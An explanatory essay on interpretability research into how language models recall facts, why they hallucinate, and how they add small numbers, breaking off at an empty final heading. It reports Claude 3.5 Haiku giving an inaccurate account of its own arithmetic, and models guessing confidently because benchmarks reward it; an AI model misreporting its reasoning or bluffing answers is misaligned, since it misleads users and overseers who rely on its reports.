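Othello-GPT passes the test of altering an intermediate value, which a lookup table would fail, but it computes that value using heuristics. It is fair to say both that it learned patterns and that it works out the position, whereas the argument that a text predictor does not calculate works only if those descriptions are incompatible. Training a model to predict text favours probable answers, especially when the model is unsure, but does not determine how the model produces them. Pretrained language models also use heuristics for small sums, which researchers could have discovered only by examining the models' internals.

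## How a model recalls facts, and why it can sound sure of ones it lacks

A model could answer "47 + 25 =" by lookup, by heuristics or by an algorithm. But nothing in the Space Needle's name determines that the tower is in Seattle, so a model that correctly completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" without outside help must have stored the connection in its weights. Recalling a fact is therefore the closest a language model comes to looking something up, but it differs from consulting a table in ways that explain some of the stranger mistakes models make, including invented facts.

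### Neurons as keys and values

MLP neurons do much of the storing. Neuron $n$ adds its fixed list $v_n$, scaled by its firing strength $a_n$, and that strength depends on a second fixed list, $k_n$:

$$a_n = f(x \cdot k_n)$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers at the current position, and $x \cdot k_n$ is their sum weighted by the entries of $k_n$. In the simplest version, $f$ turns negative results into zero, so the neuron fires when $x$ is similar enough to $k_n$. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) calls $k_n$ a key and $v_n$ a value, after a kind of computer memory that returns a stored value when given its key. In the paper's illustration, one key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value makes the word "while" more likely.

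To find out what real keys respond to, the researchers picked 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they collected the 25 training passages that made it fire most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers, the passages often just ended in the same word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

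The values were harder to interpret. The researchers turned each value into a ranking of the whole vocabulary, then checked whether the top token was the one that followed the passage that most strongly activated the neuron. In the upper layers, it was for up to 3.5 per cent of neurons, compared with 0.0004 per cent for random guessing. The values therefore carry information about the next token, but most don't rank it first.

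A single neuron seldom determines the model's answer. Between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's 4,096 neurons fired on a typical passage, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron. The model adds up hundreds of partial contributions, rather than retrieving a whole record from one place as a database does. Researchers still use the key-value description, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares it with sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to extract readable features.

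### From the subject to the answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J recall facts, layer by layer. The study used about 1,200 prompts for each model, all of which that model completed correctly. For example, the correct completion of "Beats Music is owned by" was "Apple".

Only attention moves information between positions, so the researchers blocked it selectively. When they stopped the last position from attending to the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words, such as "is owned by", in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

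Meanwhile, the model has added information about the subject at the subject's own position. The researchers read this position by treating its numbers as if they came from the final layer and listing the 50 top-ranked tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the listed tokens were distinctive words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Before any layer had run, the share was 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J, measured on the average of the input vectors for the subject's tokens. The early MLP layers accounted for most of the increase.

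Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the attribute that the relation specifies. This was observed in about 70 per cent of predictions. The heads often had links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so a model can store facts in attention heads as well as in MLP neurons.

These models process text from left to right, so when GPT-J reaches the word "Music" it has no information about the ownership question that follows. It gathers many associations with Beats Music, and a later position selects one of them. A database, by contrast, fetches only the field named in the query.

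### Editing a fact

If a fact is stored in a model's weights, researchers should be able to find it and change it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to do both with GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

To find where a model stores facts, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* ran the model three times on each prompt. The first run was normal. The second added random noise to the subject's tokens, which usually spoiled the answer. The third kept the noise but restored one internal state to its value from the first run. If this brings back the right answer, the restored state carries information about the fact. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP output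 accounted for much more of this recovery than attention did.

To change a fact, they treated the values in one middle layer as a matrix $W$ that converts keys into values. They recorded the key $k_*$ that the layer produces for "Space Needle" and searched for a value $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris". Then they changed the matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

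If you multiply $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$, the fraction reduces to $v_* - Wk_*$, so the result is exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and including it disturbs other facts as little as possible.

On 7,500 invented facts, the edit made the false answer more probable than the true one essentially every time, and in 96.4 per cent of cases with reworded prompts. For related subjects that should not have changed, the true answer was more probable 75.4 per cent of the time, down from 78.1 per cent before editing. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he often collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister. It wrongly described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, as it had before the edit.

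In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this apparently strong evidence shows where the model keeps its facts. They compared tracing and editing on each of 652 facts in GPT-J. If tracing finds where a fact is, editing should work best at the layer where the trace is strongest, but it didn't. Edits reached 99 per cent of the maximum score at layer 6 and more than 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, even though many facts seemed to be elsewhere. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

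A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can override a fact, but not that the layer stored it. An edit may work at a layer that doesn't store the fact because every layer adds to the same running total, so a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. The tracing results are still evidence of where information about the subject passes during a run. Together with the facts found in attention heads, they suggest that a model spreads a fact over many components.

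### Two facts in a chain

Some questions need two stored facts. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used an attribution graph to see whether Claude 3.5 Haiku does the same.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the name of some capital city. The Texas features and the features that promote a capital both activate features that promote "Austin". Interventions on the real model mostly confirmed these links. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones that promote a capital, and the model named the capital of another state. Suppressing the features that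 promote a capital made the model give an answer that wasn't a capital.

The researchers changed the answer to "Sacramento" by swapping Texas for California, using features they had found by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they swapped in places that were not US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer.

The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to "Austin" that skips Texas. Dallas and Austin often appear together in text, so associating them would help with prediction whatever the question. Both paths add to the logit for "Austin". A correct answer to a two-step question is therefore weak evidence that a model took both steps, and even when it did, part of its confidence may come from the direct path.

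Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The Dallas case shows that one model can chain facts, but not how often it does.

### Facts that work in only one direction

A database of films and their directors can find the director of a film or the films of a director. Language models often cannot reverse a fact in this way. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named and tested this failure in *The Reversal Curse*.

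*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes a test that used imaginary celebrities. GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random so that the facts could not have been in any model's earlier training data. They then trained models further on sentences about these celebrities. Some celebrities appeared only with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others only with the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne". When the researchers gave the models a description from the name-first group and asked for the name, the right name was no more likely than a random one.

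Keys and values may explain why recall depends on the order in which a fact is stated. A neuron that fires on "Daphne Barrington" and promotes the film's title doesn't help when the title comes first. Meng and colleagues found the same limit when they edited a model's weights. They had to make separate changes for "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle."

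The reversal curse depends partly on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text using the words on both sides. On one reversed task, GLM scored about 80 per cent and Llama scored 0. Further training with a new method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that more text alone is a poor remedy, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may occur in only one order. They trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computing. The curse applies only to facts in the weights, so a model that has the sentence about Daphne Barrington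 in its prompt can usually answer in either direction.

A database can also test a stored value without displaying it, such as when it selects everyone born in an even-numbered month. In 2023, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li tested whether language models trained on invented biographies could do the same. The models could state a person's date of birth, but they did badly when asked whether the month was even or odd unless they had learned to write out the month first.

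Spelling can cause similar trouble. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that when DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. The Dallas example shows that a model can sometimes use a fact it has not written down, so working without written steps limits only some operations.

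### Familiar names and invented answers

A base model always continues the text, even when it lacks the relevant fact. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", using an invented name and leaving out the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant. The model continued with "Pickleball". In training text, a sentence like this nearly always ends with a sport, so naming one is a good prediction.

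When a user asked the assistant the question, it replied with an apology for having no record of a sports figure of that name, a response it had learned in post-training. The researchers found a group of features that promote such apologies, which they label "can't answer". The conversation format activates these features by default, and features that respond to unfamiliar names activate them further.

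Michael Jordan's name, by contrast, activates features for familiar people and for questions with known answers, and these suppress the "can't answer" features. Other features then promote "Basketball".

The researchers tested this account by altering the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model stopped apologising and named a sport apparently at random, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features during the Jordan question, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the Jordan question, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

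This mechanism helps explain a real error. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, it declined to answer. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several of the "known answer" features, which kept the model from declining. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

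The circuit responded to Karpathy's name being familiar, whether or not the model could recall what he had written. Once the apology was suppressed, the model produced a likely title, as a base model would. Here the model made up the answer itself, whereas models sometimes reach a correct answer and then give a false account of how they reached it.

Readers can't tell from the wording when a token had a low probability, because the software shows only the token. A date the model gave a probability of 1 in 100 looks the same as one it gave 99 in 100, and people tend to trust an answer that sounds confident.

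### Why training and grading reward guesses

Lindsey and colleagues describe how one model declines to answer or fails to decline. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, ask why models invent so much in the first place. They argue that a base model will state falsehoods even if its training text contains none.

Suppose someone has to sort a list of statements into true and false. Half of the list is true statements, drawn as often as they occur in text, and half is false ones picked at random from a set $\mathcal{E}$. A language model can do the sorting if we accept every statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of false statements. Each false statement makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the list. If the model wrongly accepts one, it must also generate that statement more than twice as often as it appears in the list.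 A similar argument covers the true statements it rejects, and the result is

$$\text{rate of false output} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{sorting error} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements, which is small compared with $|\mathcal{E}|$ when each birthday has 364 wrong dates. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is roughly how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. Training keeps $\delta$ small, because if it were large, simply rescaling the probabilities would reduce the loss.

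A model can't tell a person's true birthday from a false one if the true one never appeared in its training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many birthdays are missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is slightly lower, at 19 per cent for a perfectly calibrated model with a billion training examples.

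The theory fits the fact that models rarely get national capitals wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training data. It fits false citations less well, because most publications are also mentioned repeatedly. In the later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that neural networks may be worse than a database at storing titles.

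None of this means a model must invent facts after post-training. A program with a list of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never invent anything. Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants don't come closer to this because of how they are graded. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero, guessing always has a higher expected score than "I don't know", even with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

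The journal version tested a simple remedy on four leading models from 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. The wrong-answer figures below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
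| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it would lower every model's place in a ranking based on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If the penalty is 3 points, a model with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - 3(1-p)$, so it should answer only when $p$ is above 0.75. Without the check, all four models would have scored higher by never answering if the penalty were 3 or 9 points.

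A later model had the same weakness. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57 per cent on one knowledge test in April 2026. On 86 per cent of the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

### Objections to the account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that grading is irrelevant. They write that a transformer has to produce a next token and has no internal way to detect that it lacks a fact, so no reward can teach it when to decline. In their experiments, only an outside program that checked each answer against a store of facts prevented all false answers.

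The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku is evidence against this. "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and the features that promote it depend on whether a name is familiar. Ackermann and Emanuilov anticipate this objection and argue that learned refusals are just another pattern, but the remedy requires only a pattern that appears mostly when the model lacks the answer. Their outside program shows that checking works when the store covers the question, but it doesn't rule out a remedy inside the model.

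Differences between models are also evidence against a purely architectural cause. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and told them they could answer "NA". The share of answers that claimed knowledge of a species ranged from 0.5 per cent for GPT-5 nano to 92 per cent for a small Llama model. Questions about invented species are easier than questions about Karpathy's papers, though, because a model only has to detect that the names are unfamiliar.

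*Innovation* (2026) points to an oddity in the framework that Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, which counts a statement as a fact only if it belongs to the collection of documents that the training text comes from. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it correctly added two numbers whose sum no article contains. The newer account builds on this framework but avoids the problem by dividing statements into valid ones and errors from the start.

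The claim about grading is harder to test than the claim about base models. The experiment with four models shows that accuracy scores would discourage one useful remedy, but it doesn't show how much such scores have shaped the assistants people use. The effect of training on human preferences is also uncertain. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces hallucination, while *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the effect as still debated.

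The statistical argument is strongest for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, because nothing a model has learned about other people helps it predict the next person's birthday. Addition does have a pattern, so a model that has seen enough sums could work out one it has never seen. A missing fact is therefore not enough to explain a wrong answer to a sum, and the cause must lie in the procedure the model uses.

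## How a model adds two small numbers

Most of what researchers know about how models add and subtract small numbers comes from problems such as 36 + 59 and 226 − 68. Many models can write the answer as a single token, so they have to produce all of it in one forward pass, with nowhere to write down a carried 1. Several groups have looked inside models as they do this, and their findings overlap a good deal, but the groups disagree about whether the procedure counts as an algorithm.

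### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied two sizes of Llama 3 along with GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and described Llama3-8B in the most detail. To find its arithmetic circuit, they patched each MLP layer and each attention head in turn, on problems the model had answered correctly. Addition needed six heads and multiplication twenty. Three heads served all four operations, one for each number and one for the operator.

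Before these heads copy a number, the first MLP layer adds information about it. One neuron in that layer fires for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. For "226 - 68 =", the last position therefore receives information about 226, 68 and the minus sign, and MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards use it to produce 158.

The 96 per cent of performance that this circuit preserved is a statement about logits, and it is easy to read too much into it. Let $N$ be the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token. The measure, called faithfulness, is

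$$F = \frac{N_{\text{circuit}} - N_{\varnothing}}{N_{\text{model}} - N_{\varnothing}}$$

where $N_{\varnothing}$ is the value after the researchers replace every component's output with its average. $N_{\text{model}}$ is 1, because the whole model gets all these problems right. Suppose $N_{\varnothing}$ were 0.5. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96 would then have an $N$ of 0.98. If the highest logit were 20, the right answer's would be 19.6, and some wrong answer would be about 1.5 times as likely. A circuit can score well on this measure and still get a sum wrong.

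The researchers then patched single neurons. In each of the later layers, they could keep only the 200 most influential neurons, about 1.5 per cent, and replace the rest with their averages without much loss. That left 3,200 neurons for each operation. To see what these neurons respond to, the researchers charted each one's activity for every pair of numbers from 0 to 300. Many charts showed recognisable stripes, blocks or grids, and the researchers sorted them into five types.

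| Type of rule | When the neuron fires | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | A number or the result leaves a given remainder | The first number is even |
| Digit pattern | A number or the result has certain digits in certain places | 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same | In subtraction, the neuron promotes 0 |
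| Several results | The answer to a division is one of a few numbers | The answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

A neuron counted as following a rule if at least 60 per cent of the problems the rule covers were among those that activated the neuron most. By this test, 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons followed at least one rule. Some respond to the result and promote matching answers directly. Others respond to only one of the two numbers and often supply information to later layers instead.

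The rules narrow down the answer together. For 226 − 68, a rule for results from 150 to 180 and a rule for results ending in 8 leave 158, 168 and 178. A third rule, for results with a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, would eliminate all but 158. Each neuron slightly raises the logits of all the numbers that fit its rule, and 158 gets the highest total because it fits the most rules. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules have no order and don't depend on one another.

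In the first of two tests of this idea, the researchers silenced every neuron that followed one particular rule. Accuracy had averaged 95 per cent. On problems that fit the rule, it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on problems that didn't fit. It fell no further partly because other rules still favoured the right answer, and partly because some neurons fail to fire on problems their rule covers.

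The second test is more convincing. For each problem, the researchers worked out from the arithmetic alone which rules should apply, then silenced the neurons that most closely matched those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than silencing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

They also compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, so the errors don't seem to come from having too few rules that apply. But those neurons' combined contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly lower. This difference is small enough that it probably explains only some of the errors.

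Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, so the researchers could see when the rules appeared. The rules built up gradually, and at every stage examined, the neurons that still applied them at the end of training already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance. The researchers saw no switch like the one in the small clock-arithmetic network, which stored its training sums first and later used rotation. But the earliest copy they studied could already do arithmetic well, so the comparison gives little evidence about earlier training.

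### Numbers as waves

A rule such as "the result is even" holds for every second number, and "the result ends in 8" holds for every tenth. A pattern that repeats at a fixed interval is a wave, which suggests that the same neurons can also be described in terms of waves.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL further on sums of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.74 per cent of unseen sums right. They read a provisional answer after each layer by treating that layer's output as if it were the last layer's. Between layers 20 and 30, the provisional answer was seldom right but often within 10 of the correct answer, and later layers corrected it.

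For "Put together 15 and 93", some components raised the logits of all the numbers near 108. Others raised the logits of evenly spaced numbers across the whole range; one MLP layer, for example, favoured even numbers. The researchers used a Fourier transform to break these patterns into waves, and found that a few waves accounted for most of them. Some waves were long, rising and falling over hundreds of numbers, and others were short, repeating every 2, 2.5, 5 or 10. The sum of the five largest waves in the final logits peaked at 108.

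To check that the model depended on the waves, the researchers filtered them out of its attention layers, its MLP layers or both. These are the percentages of sums it then got right.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long waves | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
| Short waves | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

Without long waves in the MLP layers, the model was typically wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in the attention layers, it was wrong by less than 6. The long waves therefore set the rough size of the answer, and the short ones determine the exact number within that range. In the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, by contrast, attention heads mainly moved information and MLPs did the arithmetic. GPT-2 XL may divide the work differently because it had extra training on sums.

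The model learned the waves from ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network only on sums, starting from random weights, it developed no short waves, reached only 94.4 per cent accuracy and was often wrong by exactly one. A smaller version, GPT-2 small, reached only 54 per cent, but it reached 100 per cent when the researchers gave it the lists of numbers that a text-trained model uses for its number tokens and started everything else at random. Predicting text produced a way of representing numbers that made addition much easier to learn.

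### The helix and the clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, turned the waves into a formula. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without any further training, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. According to their formula, the model's internal state at the token for a number $a$ is approximately

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,\big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\,\big]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

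The brackets hold nine quantities: the number itself and the two coordinates of a point on each of four circles. Adding one to the number moves the point on the first circle halfway round and the point on the last circle a hundredth of the way round. The matrix $C$ spreads these nine quantities over the thousands of numbers in the model's internal state. With a single circle, the formula would describe an ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase on which each number is one step above the last.

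Researchers tested the formula by patching. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted the model's real internal state for the right one, which raised the right answer's logit by up to 8.34. Inserting the formula's nine-part approximation of that state raised it by up to 7.21, or 86 per cent as much. A formula with the same number of terms but no waves raised it by at most 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no useful effect, so the formula doesn't work merely because it is flexible enough to fit anything.

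They argue that the model adds the numbers by the rotation method that the clock-arithmetic network learned, which they call the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, this method has four stages.

1. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's own token.
2. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both helices to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum.
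4. MLP layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits.

For the third stage, they propose the same cosine formula as that network, $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$, with $\alpha = 2\pi a/T$ and $\beta = 2\pi b/T$ on each circle. This is how it would work for 36 + 59, with full turns left out.

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | Sums below 200 that fit |
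| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 and 195 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the last circle, so the shorter circles help separate them, as the second speed does on the 12-hour clock. Under the same scoring, with every circle counting equally, 95 would score 4.00 in total, while 94 and 96 would each score 1.12. The next-highest scores would be 3.81, for 85 and 105. However, 195 would also score 4.00 because it matches 95 on all four circles, so the model needs the straight-line part of the helix to tell them apart.

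A model that adds this way should tend to be off by exactly ten when it is wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that 93 per cent of GPT-J's errors were multiples of ten, as were all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's. They take this as evidence that the closed models also use waves. The evidence is weak, though, because a person who forgets to carry a 1 in column addition is also off by exactly ten.

The Clock seems to explain only part of GPT-J's behaviour. About 1 per cent of the model's neurons were enough to complete 80 per cent of the prompts. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to those neurons with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75 per cent of that performance, which suggests that the wave description alone would get about 60 per cent of the prompts right. They could not isolate the cosine formula in the model, so the central step of the method is still a hypothesis. Even without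 these changes, GPT-J gets about a fifth of the sums wrong. Llama3.1-8B gets 98 per cent right, but the helix for the sum had less effect on its answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect its more complicated neurons are the reason, and suggest the Clock may be one of several methods working together.

### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 to 8, August's number, to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Earlier work had shown that it arranges the months in a circle, but it does not find the answer by moving six places round that circle.

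The best evidence for this comes from moving internal states between prompts. When the researchers took the part that represents the answer from the August question and put it into an ordinary sum, the model tended to output 14 and never output a month. This worked even for some questions that the model got wrong, such as what month falls twenty months after October. In 63 per cent of the transfers from wrongly answered questions, the model output the right sum (30, in this example), so it had added correctly and then failed to turn the result into a month.

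The transfer also made 114 more likely, sometimes more likely than 14. This is expected of a code whose longest circle has a period of 100, because 14 and 114 sit at the same point on every circle.

Much of the addition takes place in layer 18, where the researchers identified 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer. They fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Silencing all 28 cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent. Silencing all the other MLP neurons in the layer instead cut it only to 86 per cent. Most of the new errors came from sums of two large numbers, perhaps because the search had missed some neurons with long periods.

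Unlike simpler neurons, each of Llama's neurons computes two weighted sums and multiplies them. The cosine formula requires products of this kind. When the question was about months, weekdays or hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons had one sum that responded to the starting point and another that responded to the amount to add. In one neuron, for example, the first sum responded when the hour was a multiple of 5, and the second when the number of hours to add left a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Each neuron then adds an arrow of a certain length on the circle for its period, and the arrows in a group add up to an arrow that points at the right remainder.

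On plain sums, all 28 neurons mixed the two numbers in both halves of the product, so the clean separation does not hold in the simplest case. Feucht and colleagues also warn that the mechanism may be specific to this model. The underlying representation seems more widespread. *Close enough?* (2026) cites work by Štefánik and colleagues, who found similar wave-like representations of numbers in several families of models.

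### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and drew an attribution graph. In it, two paths run side by side. One is approximate. Features for adding "something near 57" lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to one for sums near 92. The other path deals only with last digits. A feature for numbers that end in 9 leads to one for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9, which leads to one for sums that end in 5. The two paths meet in features that promote 95. (Asked how it got the answer, Haiku described carrying the 1 instead.)

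The "6 plus 9" feature works as a small lookup table, like the single-digit sums that children memorise. It also fires in texts without a plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, it fires where a period starts at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next entry should be minute 45.

Academic citations give the clearest case. The volumes of the journal *Polymer* are numbered by year from 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Haiku reads a citation to volume 36 and predicts the year, the "6 plus 9" feature is active, along with four other features from the graphs for plain sums and some that represent when the journal was founded. The model might have remembered that volume 36 appeared in 1995, since many papers cite it. To test this, the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", which should give a last digit of 8.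 The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

The same features can also supply an intermediate result. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku answered 27. The features for 4 + 5 made 9 a more likely answer, but other features indicated that a multiplication remained, and these helped pass the 9 on to the next step.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this kind of reuse more systematically in three Llama 3 models. They posed the same problems as bare sums, word problems and Python code, and ranked the most important neurons separately for each format. The three rankings agreed best when they counted only the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, which suggests that the formats share a small core of neurons. They then took problems that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from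 the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits for each format. However, the successful run had already found the answer, so the activity copied from it may have supplied that answer instead of repairing the calculation. The result still shows that the same neurons can carry the answer whether the problem is written as a story or as code.

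### Why a rough sum and a last digit are enough

A sum near 92 and a last digit of 5 can together determine the answer exactly. If the approximate path narrows the sum to the range 88 to 97, the answer must be 95, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5.

More generally, let $s$ be the true sum and $e$ the estimate. The other numbers with the same last digit are 10, 20 or more away from $s$. The estimate is $|e - s|$ away from the true sum and at least $10 - |e - s|$ away from any rival, so choosing the nearest number with the right last digit gives the true sum whenever

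$$|e - s| < 5$$

Haiku's estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so it is close enough to identify 95 as the sum. Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten would be too imprecise, because 36 + 59 would become 40 + 60 = 100, which is equally far from 95 and 105. Rounding to the nearest five always works for whole numbers, because each number is then off by at most 2 and the sum by at most 4.

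With that rule, a program could add any two numbers from 0 to 99 using two small tables. One would hold the sums of multiples of five from 0 to 100, with 21 × 21 = 441 entries. The other would hold the last digits of single-digit sums, with 100 entries. A single table of every sum would need 10,000. Haiku's features are less tidy than these tables, and nobody has shown that its estimates always fall within 5 of the true sum. But the method always gives the right answer if the estimate and the last digit are both accurate.

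By the definitions used here, each path is a heuristic, because it narrows down the answer without determining it. Together they form an algorithm for two-digit addition if both are always accurate enough. An algorithm can include a lookup table, since column addition also depends on remembering that 6 and 9 make 15. The main difference is that this method extends poorly to longer numbers. Column addition repeats the same steps for each new digit, but the estimate here has to be within 5 however long the numbers are, so a rough table for three-digit numbers would need about 40,000 entries.

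### Whether to call it an algorithm

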